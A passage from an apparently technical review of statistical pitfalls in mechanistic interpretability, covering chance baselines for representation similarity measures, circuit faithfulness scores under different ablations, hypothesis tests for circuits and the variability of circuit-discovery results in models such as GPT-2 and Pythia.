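T = (V₁ − V₂)² / (σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂) + nF² / (λ₁²σ₁² + λ₂²σ₂²),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the groups' shares of the n points, and F is the variance of all points minus the weighted average of V₁ and V₂. The first term grows when one group is more spread out, and the second when the groups have different centres. If both groups come from the same distribution, T follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom (k − 1 for k groups) in large samples.

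Suppose two groups of 100 points have variances of 0.50 and 0.60, both with σ = 0.30, and the variance of all 200 points is 0.58. Then F = 0.03 and T = 5.6 + 4.0 = 9.6, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. The groups explain only 0.03/0.58, or 5%, of the variance. With ten times as many points and the same variances, T would be 96, but the groups would still explain 5% of the variance.

Müller and colleagues prefer to examine the two terms separately, partly because they are unsure why the second is scaled as it is. Dubey and Müller recommend bootstrap or permutation versions of the test for small groups, which were more accurate in their simulations. The standard test also assumes that points are independent, but representations of tokens from the same text usually are not. *A Generalized Fréchet Test for Object Data with Unequal Repeated Measurements* (2025) extends the method to repeated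 measurements of the same subject.

### A baseline for the lengths of attention keys

Some simpler measures of spread have a chance level that can be calculated from a formula. In *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, Balasubramanian (2026) measured the variation in attention key lengths with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If every coordinate of a key is an independent normal variable with mean zero and the same variance, this coefficient is about 1/√(2 × head dimension), which is 0.088 for 64 dimensions and 0.063 for 128.

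| Model | Head dimension | Observed variation | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 0.151 | 0.088 | 1.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 64 | 0.307 | 0.088 | 3.5 |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 0.258 | 0.088 | 2.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 128 | 0.289 | 0.063 | 4.6 |
| Pythia 1B | 256 | 0.254 | 0.044 | 5.7 |

Dividing by the chance baseline changes how the models rank. GPT-2 XL has the highest raw variation, but Pythia 1B is furthest above chance. Pythia 160M and Pythia 1B have almost the same raw variation, but Pythia 1B's ratio to chance is twice as large.

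The comparison supports only the claim that keys are not evenly spread random vectors, which is weaker than Balasubramanian's conclusion that key length carries information. If a random key varied equally in eight directions, the same formula would give 1/√16, or 0.25, which is close to the observed values for several models. The study finds that the keys vary mostly in a few directions, so a better null would use random vectors with the same average and variance in each direction as the real keys.

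### Measures of similarity between representations

A related group of measures compares two sets of representations, such as those from the same layer in two networks. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) computes the similarity between each network's representations of every pair of inputs, then measures how well the two resulting tables agree, from 0 to 1. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds directions in the two networks whose activations correlate strongly and averages the correlations. Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance.

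*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested whether these measures are sensitive to changes that alter a network's function and insensitive to changes that do not. It compared BERT models trained from different random starting weights and found that, by PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model.

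They also deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained probes to classify sentiment from what remained. They counted a change as detected once it exceeded the distance between models with different starting weights:

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
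| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA missed a large loss of information because its value depends mostly on the strongest directions. In broader tests on language models, Ding and colleagues correlated each measure with differences in probe accuracy or in performance on unusual inputs. The average rank correlations were close, at 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. No measure did well on the hardest tests.

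Later work has extended these tests and questioned what they can establish. *ReSi* (2024) is a broader benchmark that also uses cases with a known answer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that very similar representations imply similar function, but networks often function similarly with quite different representations. A large measured distance between two equally capable networks may therefore be correct. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, shows that CKA is also insensitive to how information is distributed over individual neurons. Rotating a representation left CKA at 1.000, while the agreement between random halves of its coordinates fell from 0.903 to nearly zero.

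None of these tests gives a chance level for a raw similarity score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that the chance level of standard CKA rises with the width d of the networks relative to the number of inputs n. For two unrelated sets of random activations with equal variance in every direction, it is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. Real activations usually vary mainly along fewer directions, which lowers the chance level. Corrected versions of CKA remove much of this bias. For a measure of the fraction of k nearest neighbours that two networks share, the chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width.

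Searching for the best-matching pair of layers raises the chance level further, especially in deep networks. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffle which inputs correspond and repeat the whole search. They rescale the score in the same way as adjusted IIA, but use a high percentile of the shuffled scores, such as the 95th, as the null. Any observed score below that percentile becomes zero. They used this correction to test the claim that networks converge on the same representation as they get larger, even across images and text. With CKA and similar measures, the trend largely disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained significant, but agreement about how far apart those neighbours are did not.

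## Circuit faithfulness scores

Researchers usually score a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour when they ablate everything else. The same circuit can score well below or well above 1 depending on how they do the ablation, and even a score of exactly 1 does not show that the network relies on the circuit.

### Keeping the circuit and ablating the rest

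1. Choose a task and a measure of performance, such as the network's preference for the right name over the wrong one.
2. Run the full network on a set of prompts and record its average performance.
3. Run it again, replacing the activations of everything outside the circuit.
4. Compare the two results.

The usual normalisation is

faithfulness = (circuit − floor) / (full model − floor).

The floor is the performance that counts as nothing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) sets it by ablating the entire network. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who found the name-completion (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small, divided the circuit's performance by the full model's, which amounts to a floor of zero. If the full model's preference for the right answer is 4.0 units, the choice has these effects:

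| Circuit's preference | Score with a floor of 0 | Score with a floor of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 4.6 | 1.15 | 1.30 |

In the second row, the circuit does no better than a fully ablated network, yet it scores 0.50 if the researcher assumes a floor of zero.

A score is above 1 when the ablated components were, on balance, lowering the full model's preference for the right answer. GPT-2 small has attention heads that do this in the name task. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts had an average score of 1.01. Scores of 1.15 and 0.85 are equally far from the full model's behaviour. A negative score means that the circuit does worse than the floor. If the floor is zero, the circuit prefers the wrong answer.

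The formula is unreliable when the full model barely exceeds the floor, because the denominator is close to zero. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, reports the score as invalid in such cases and when the full model falls below the floor.

The floor should also use the same kind of ablation as the test. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) sets its floor by ablating all attention heads and MLP neurons, but tests a circuit by ablating only MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards. The intact heads and earlier layers could lift the score above 0 even for a circuit with no neurons, so the score of that empty circuit would be a more informative floor.

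### What replaces the ablated activations

| Replacement | What it removes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component contributes | Zero may be far from the component's normal values |
| Mean over a set of prompts | Whatever varies between those prompts | The result depends on the set, and the mean may resemble no real activation |
| Value from another prompt (a swap) | Whatever differs between the two prompts | The other prompt can push the network towards a particular wrong answer |

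Zhang and Nanda (2023) systematically compared such choices in an early study, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They restored single components or a few neighbouring layers in a network running on a corrupted prompt, and did not score whole circuits. They corrupted prompts either by adding random noise to the vectors of key words or by replacing those words, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". When they looked for the layers of GPT-2 XL that recall facts, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

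In the name task, the mover heads put 58% of their attention on the correct name on normal prompts. After a swap, they behaved the same way with the names exchanged, but after noise they split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the inhibition heads recovered 104% of the lost logit difference after swaps but only 49% after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible because noise may disrupt the mechanism under study as well as remove information.

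Swapping in activations from another input can lower the floor. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all activations with means, the network was right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from an athlete in another sport, the network was never right. The circuit was also never right when they replaced the activations outside it this way. Miller and colleagues do not fault the original researchers for this, since they wanted to locate the recall of facts, not find a complete circuit.

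The replacement can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every input, so swaps leave this information intact and the connection need not be in the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection must be included. Earlier work had used zero ablation to define the true circuit but swaps to search for it, and its three search methods seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for both steps and tested individual connections throughout, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

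The choice of ablation method does not always change the result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating certain heads made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the researchers used zeros, means or values chosen for each prompt.

### Components or connections

A circuit hypothesis usually includes both components and the connections between them. If researchers ablate only the components outside the circuit, every connection among the remaining components still works, including those the hypothesis leaves out. The researchers are then testing a larger circuit than the one they proposed.

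Kevin Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for the IOI circuit using this method. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut connections instead of ablating components | Rises to almost 150% |
| Use swaps instead of means | Falls, though the difference was significant only when ablating components |
| Ablate at every token position, even those the circuit uses | Falls |
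| Compute the means from more prompts | Rises |
| Use only prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher than for the other prompts |
| Average the percentages of individual prompts | Rises |

The figure of almost 150% comes from *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a forum post that summarises the paper. According to the post, means computed from about four prompts were enough to reproduce the original 87%. The paper also lists the methods of seven earlier studies, no two of which made all the same methodological choices.

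Another of the circuits, Docstring, predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. It originally gave the right answer on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. Its score dropped sharply when Miller and colleagues restricted it to the token positions its discoverers specified. They recommend testing a circuit as researchers define it, so a circuit defined as a set of connections should be tested by cutting connections.

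Later results support the concern about Docstring. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut connections and used swaps, and found that the Docstring circuit gave the same answer as the full model in only 34% of cases, compared with 99% for the IOI circuit. The IOI score also depends heavily on the measure, because a circuit can nearly always choose the same name as the full model but prefer it much more or less strongly.

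### Logits, probabilities and KL divergence

A network gives every possible next token a raw score, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the right answer's logit is 3.0 higher than the wrong one's in the full model and 1.5 higher in the circuit. If zero faithfulness means no preference between the answers, the circuit's faithfulness in logits is 1.5/3.0, or 0.50. The corresponding probabilities of the right answer are 0.95 and 0.82, so the circuit's faithfulness in probability is (0.82 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50), or about 0.70. Both figures are correct, but a reader comparing 0.50 from one paper with 0.70 from another would see a difference between two identical circuits.

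Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that lower the right answer's score. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had a probability of 0.03 after corruption, so no head could reduce it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a reduction of at least 0.027. A head already known to work against the correct name had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected. It was detectable with the logit difference, which they recommend. Another advantage of this metric is that it is unaffected by components that raise the logits of all names equally.

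KL divergence compares the full probability distributions of the circuit and the full model. It is 0 when they match and has no upper limit. In the two-answer example it is about 0.08, which is hard to interpret without a reference value. KL divergence also counts changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift in probability between two irrelevant words.

### Averages that hide errors

Suppose the full model's preference is 1 unit on one prompt and 7 on another, while the circuit's is 2 and 6. Both average 4, so the circuit scores 100% even though it is off by 1 unit on each prompt. Scoring the prompts separately gives 200% and 86%, which average 143%. The order of averaging changed the IOI score for the same reason.

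A completely wrong hypothesis can get a perfect faithfulness score when changes on individual inputs cancel out in the average. Suppose a network should answer whether exactly one of p and q is true, but it outputs p, which is right on half of the inputs. A researcher who believes that only q matters replaces p with a random value, and the network is still right half the time. Average accuracy is unchanged, so by that measure the hypothesis accounts for all of the network's performance.

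In Miller and colleagues' experiments, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and some prompts scored over 10,000%. Very small denominators produce these extreme scores. If the full model's preference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%. Averaging the absolute difference between the two preferences on each prompt avoids both problems. In the two-prompt example, this gives an error of 1 unit, or 25% of the full model's average preference.

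A circuit with a low average error can still have large errors on some inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits, including IOI and Docstring, on the inputs where each circuit's output diverged most from the full model's.

### Higher scores and worse circuits

Even if absolute scores are hard to interpret, researchers might hope that the higher-scoring of two circuits is the better one. Geng and colleagues tested this on pairs of circuits with equal numbers of parts. They scored each circuit on 100 prompts with KL divergence, using swaps, means or zeros. On 100 other prompts, they measured how well its answers matched the full model's, always using swaps. They then counted the pairs in which the more faithful circuit did worse on this second measure. (For Greater-Than, a task in which the model has to complete a range of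 years with a later year, they counted valid completions instead of matches.)

| Pairs compared | Swaps | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited versions of the IOI circuit | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Edited versions of the Greater-Than circuit | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Circuits from four search methods, on four tasks | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |

With zero ablation on Greater-Than, ranking circuits by faithfulness was no better than a coin flip, which would be wrong about half the time, and the wrongly preferred circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse. Changing the measure did not help much. For circuits from the search methods, with swaps, the error rate was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with logit difference and 17.6% with probability difference.

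Some of these errors are small. For the edited circuits with swaps, the median loss from choosing the wrong circuit was 1 percentage point, or one prompt out of 100. Only 333 of the 2,879 errors led to a loss of 5 points or more. The results for means and zeros also depend partly on how the task is defined, since Geng and colleagues judged them by behaviour under swaps. If the ablation helps define the task, as Miller and colleagues argue, some disagreement is unavoidable. This does not explain the errors that occurred when swaps were used throughout.

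Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the altered inputs a circuit receives when everything around it is ablated. To test this, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the ablated signals to their normal values, trying up to 50 sets of signals per pair. In 96 cases, one of these sets corrected the ranking, both on the original prompts and on new ones. This is good evidence that the surrounding signals affect the ranking. It would be stronger if they had run the same search on correctly ranked pairs as a control, because a search of that size might reverse many of those rankings too.

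### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Faithfulness scores lack null hypotheses, which Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) supplied in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They tested two circuits in small transformers compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained models: induction, IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Passed | Failed |
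|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outperforms the full model on 40–60% of inputs | Both compiled circuits | All four discovered circuits |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the network's performance is unrelated to the full model's | Both compiled circuits, induction | IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring |
| Minimality | Each connection matters more than 90% of randomly added ones | Both compiled circuits, induction, Docstring (see below) | IOI, Greater-Than |
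| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | All four discovered circuits, against random circuits of various sizes | Depends on the size of the random circuits |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | All four, against random circuits from the rest of the network | Docstring, against random circuits from the whole network |

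In the first three tests, the null describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the test fails to reject the null. A test with too little data would therefore pass almost any circuit. Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw.

The equivalence test counts how often a circuit outperforms the full model but ignores by how much, so it can show that the two differ without showing that the difference matters. The induction circuit outperformed the full model on 3% of inputs, Greater-Than on 7%, Docstring on 10% and IOI on 24%. A circuit that was always worse than the model by a trivial amount would fail the test, and one with large errors in both directions could pass.

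To test minimality, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections and measure the change in performance. They repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times to get a distribution of how much an unnecessary connection matters, then compare each of the circuit's own connections with it, using a Bonferroni correction. About half of the Greater-Than circuit's connections and a fifth of IOI's could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. They describe the Docstring circuit as minimal in their main results, but report in an appendix that fewer than half of its connections differed significantly from the random ones.

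The last two tests compare a circuit with random circuits. Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by combining the paths of random walks from the network's input to its output until the circuit reaches a chosen size. They draw 100 of these, and a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to pass the sufficiency test at the 5% level.

Whether a circuit passes depends heavily on the size chosen for the random circuits. A small random circuit will usually lack something essential, so it is easy to beat. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits scored higher than every one of 100 random sets of connections of the same size, so the comparison could not separate the better circuits from the worse. Larger random circuits are harder to beat because they are more likely to contain the whole candidate. Shi and colleagues report that the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly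 more faithful even than random circuits with 90% of the full model's size, while the induction and Docstring circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits at 30%.

A circuit can score far better than random circuits without being the best of its size. Geng and colleagues ran four search methods on the Docstring task and kept circuits with as many connections as the published one. For three of the methods, the average circuit matched the full model's answers more often than the published circuit did. Circuits from other search methods, or slightly edited versions of the candidate, are therefore a stricter reference set than random circuits.

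The choice of ablation also affects tests of necessity. With swaps, but not with zero ablation, removing the entire network did less damage on IOI and Greater-Than than removing only the published circuit. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, especially with swaps.

### Redundancy and rival circuits

A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit can produce the behaviour under a particular ablation. The network may still have other ways to produce it.

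Suppose either of two heads alone produces the full preference of 4.0 units, and having both adds nothing. A circuit containing only one of the heads has a faithfulness score of 1.00. Ablating either head alone from the full network has no effect, because the other still produces the full preference. A reader could conclude from the faithfulness scores that each head is a complete explanation, or from the single-head ablations that neither matters.

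Researchers can look for such redundancy by removing the circuit and keeping everything else. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* normalises the result in the same way as faithfulness and calls it completeness. The ideal completeness is 0, which means removing the circuit does as much damage as ablating the whole network.

*Sparse Transformer* found that the two scores can disagree. With 20 neurons, 14 of its 16 circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but removing the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For some words, such as "mirror", a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but the word kept much of its probability when the circuit was removed. The paper takes this as a sign of redundant pathways. Removing 11 random neurons in one example left 99.8% of the probability, so the number of neurons removed does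 not by itself explain the damage from removing the circuits.

*MechRL* (2026) trains a program to find circuits by rewarding faithfulness, and warns that a high score may be an artefact of the reward. It therefore checks that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, that a random circuit of the same size fails, and that the circuit contains components known from earlier research. The last check is possible only for behaviours that researchers have already studied.

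Stricter tests of the mechanism, such as causal scrubbing, are harder for circuits to pass. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace a component's activation with one from any other input that their hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, performance should not change. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation and reports that in early experiments even one part of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy. The paper argues that mean ablation is still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, and confirms that removing the circuits destroys performance.

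In very small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The forum post *How far can observation take us* repeats the search in a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several circuits with different neurons gave the right answer on all four inputs, and so did two circuits with the same number of connections but different wiring. Four inputs are a weak test, since random yes-or-no answers would all be right one time in 16. Adding noise and trying inputs far outside the normal range did not settle which of the two leading candidates was better.

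Follow-up experiments on this network changed the values of neurons shared by the circuit and the full network, then compared the effects on the two outputs. With extreme values, most circuits passed, probably because the neurons had reached their maximum output and no longer responded to differences in wiring. With values in the normal range, one of the two leading candidates matched the full network slightly better.

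## How much results change with the data, the seed and the analysis choices

To interpret a difference between two studies, readers need to know how much each result would vary if the researchers repeated the work. Suppose one paper reports a faithfulness of 0.85 and another reports 0.75, and each score would vary across repeats with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. A gap of 0.10 or more would appear about 16% of the time even if the circuits were equally faithful.

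The size of this spread depends on what the researchers change when they repeat the study:

| What changes | What stays the same | What reduces the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: a new sample of prompts | The network and the method | More prompts |
| Training seed: new random starting weights | The architecture, training data and method | Averaging over more trained networks |
| Method settings: the search method, the ablation or the size of the circuit | The network and the prompts | Agreement on the settings |
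| Evaluation pipeline: the texts, examples or language models used to score an explanation | The network and the feature | More examples, and agreement on the rest |

### The Jaccard index and its chance level

Researchers usually compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. If two circuits of equal size share a fraction s of their connections, the index is s/(2 − s), so an index of 0.56 means that they share about 72%.

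Random circuits also overlap. Two random sets of k connections, drawn from the m connections in a network, share k²/m on average. Dividing this by the average size of their union, 2k − k²/m, gives a chance level of about

k / (2m − k).

For 100 connections out of 1,000, that is 0.053. The chance level rises quickly as circuits take up more of the network:

| Share of the network in each circuit | Chance level of the Jaccard index |
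|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.053 |
| 30% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.82 |

Unequal circuit sizes also lower the maximum possible index. A circuit of 10 connections and one of 100 can't score more than 0.10, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. An overlap of 0.10 could therefore be the best possible result for one pair of circuits and little better than chance for another.

### Resampling the prompts

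Many automated searches estimate how much each connection affects the output on each prompt, average these effects over the prompts and keep the strongest connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much the results vary at each step.

One study computed exact effects in GPT-2 small by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its value from an altered prompt. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half the mean effect. Most circuit searches use gradients to approximate these effects, which is faster. With edge attribution patching, a common method of this kind, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

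These figures describe single prompts, and averages vary much less. With 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, and a standard deviation equal to the mean gives 10%. But the search then applies a cutoff to the average effects, and if many connections are close to it, an error of a few percent is enough to change which of them enter the circuit.

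Méloux and colleagues repeated the circuit search on 100 bootstrap datasets, on new datasets of the same kind and on paraphrased prompts to see how much the circuits themselves change. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were name completion, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement (choosing the verb form that fits a noun).

| What changed | Mean Jaccard index between circuits | Prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the full model's |
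|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The averages hide large differences between models and tasks. Under bootstrap resampling, the index for name completion was 0.67 in GPT-2 small but only 0.39 and 0.34 in the two Llama models. For agreement in GPT-2 small it was 1.00, because that circuit consisted of a single connection. Leaving out this case lowers the bootstrap average to 0.50. The paraphrase row also omits the agreement task, on which the Llama circuits made the most errors, so its 15% isn't directly comparable with the other two error rates.

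Resampling old prompts changed the circuits more than drawing new ones, which is surprising because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate the variation between fresh samples. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But for name completion in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits' error rate was 66% with resampled prompts and 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large difference, so the two experiments may have differed in some other way, such as the original set of prompts.

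### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and ran the search on the instruction-tuned Llama model with seven combinations of settings. They compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. The lowest Jaccard index was 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on name completion.

These circuits are very small. On Greater-Than, the two circuits have 10 and 28 connections and share three, which gives an index of 0.086. The highest possible index for circuits of these sizes is 0.36. On name completion, the circuits have nine and six connections and share one. In one comparison in the ordinary Llama model, the larger circuit, with 448 connections, contained all seven connections of the median circuit, but the index was only 0.016.

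The Greater-Than result is the more informative of the two low overlaps. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so two circuits with only three connections in common matched it about equally often. On name completion, both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. Neither reproduces the behaviour well, so their low overlap is weak evidence about the mechanism.

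The searches still tend to choose from the same small set of connections. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections. About half of those 464 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and a few appeared in more than 80%.

### Different circuits that work equally well

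*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits with different connections also behave differently. The paper uses five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, to continue repeated sequences of words. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture, which made five conditions. Three searches for each model and condition produced the 75 circuits mentioned earlier.

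The mean Jaccard index between circuits for the same band ranged from 0.385 in the largest model to 0.795 in the smallest. For circuits from different bands, it ranged from 0.366 to 0.763. The difference was statistically reliable in all five models but small (0.013 to 0.032), about as large as the ordinary variation between searches.

Circuit size explains only a little of the drop in overlap from the smallest model to the largest. Circuits contained about 31% of the connections in the smallest model and 2.8% in the largest, which gives chance overlaps of 0.18 and 0.014. Correcting for chance, as was done earlier for interchange intervention accuracy, lowers the overlap from 0.795 to 0.75 in the smallest model and from 0.385 to 0.38 in the largest.

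The researchers then took the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits, added them to a core of connections found in every condition, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the band where the search had found them. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the accuracy that the core lacked.

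Repeated searches on the same band gave a similar result. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits, but a circuit from one search performed about as well on another search's prompts. The paper concludes that the search picks from a set of interchangeable circuits.

In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The paper attributes this difference to the circuits for rarer words being larger and containing most of the connections in the circuits for common words. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, connections specific to one frequency band again transferred well (94–99%), but in four of the five models the circuits found with common words transferred better than those found with rarer words.

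### One task analysed 15,840 ways

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the search method fixed and varied the inputs. For name completion in GPT-2 small, *Explanation Multiplicity* tested combinations of seven analysis choices: the search objective, ablation, altered prompts, performance measure, size threshold, prompt wording and random seed. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold rule. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about where in the network the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves.

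The mean Jaccard index was 0.14 and the median was 0.04. The chance level was 0.003 for two circuits of the median size, 200 connections. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, was that the behaviour depended on the early layers and many components. The next most common, from 28%, was that it depended on the late layers and few components.

Circuit size accounts for much of this disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. In 47% of all pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, so their index could not exceed 0.04. Among the 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections, those of the same size all led to the same statement. When the researcher compared only circuits of equal size, the share of pairs with different statements fell from 73% to 27%.

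The comparison with random circuits also reversed when circuits of equal size were compared. Across all sizes, the real circuits led to different statements more often than random ones (73% against 68%), but at equal sizes they did so less often (27% against 42%). The real circuits therefore carry information about where the behaviour occurs, although analysts who agreed on the size would still reach different conclusions in about a quarter of cases.

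The combination of ablation and altered prompts accounted for 79% of the variance in log circuit size, while the performance measure accounted for less than 1%. Yet the performance measure, as noted earlier, had the most influence on the conclusions. Fixing the seed, which determined the sample of prompts, made almost no difference.

### Tied scores and crowded categories

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that the overlap can also depend on comparison details that papers often omit. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one whose training forced 75% of the weights to zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most selected connections.

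On proofs that both models solved, the two lists of ten heads had a mean Jaccard index of 0.666, or about eight heads in common. But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties in order of head number, so both lists favoured the same positions. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the circuits or scores, the index fell to 0.028, or roughly one shared head in every two comparisons.

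They also grouped connections by layer, component type and other properties, and compared the ten highest-scoring groups. The Jaccard index between the two models was 0.163, close to a random baseline of 0.155. Repeating the search on a single model gave 0.78–0.80, compared with 0.75–0.77 for random selections of the same size. At the midpoints of these ranges, the overlap adjusted for chance is only about 0.13. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum Jaccard index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, but here a score near 0.8 is barely above chance.

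Other findings were more reliable. Sheng and Fu ranked training conditions by circuit size, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search or represented attention heads differently. In the sparse model, they also removed the components that were in a circuit for combined proof rules but not in the circuits for the individual rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task, but stayed at 99.5% or more on the individual rules. An intervention can therefore show what a group of components contributes even if lists of top connections are unreliable.

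### Can different sets of connections be one mechanism?

Two redundant attention heads, A and B, might both send a later head the name it should copy. If one search keeps only A's connection and another keeps only B's, the Jaccard index between the two circuits is 0. If A and B find the name in the same way, it is reasonable to call this one mechanism with a spare copy. If A uses the position of the name and B detects which name appears only once, they are two mechanisms. In either case, both circuits would perform equally well on ordinary prompts.

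Circuits that overlap little can still implement the same mechanism, and circuits that perform equally well can implement different ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* draw opposite conclusions partly because each relies on a measure that cannot fully distinguish one mechanism from several.

*Explanation Multiplicity* argues that interchangeable circuits should be right and wrong on the same prompts. Its circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.015. The test is reasonable for circuits that perform the task, but the smallest circuits, a third of the total, had an accuracy of about 51%, close to chance for a choice between two names. Two circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero whatever mechanism the full network uses. Both circuits must also be tested on the same prompts, and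 in this study changing the seed changed the prompts.

Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the large circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. This is better evidence that the circuits are not completely interchangeable, but it comes only from the few prompts where they fail, and two versions of one mechanism could fail on different borderline prompts.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78–93% of prompts, but it does not correct this figure for chance. If two circuits each have accuracy a and their errors are independent, they agree on a² + (1 − a)² of prompts. The average accuracies in these models were 0.88 to 0.96, so independent errors would produce 79–92% agreement, which is close to the observed range. On this measure, the two papers' findings may not conflict.

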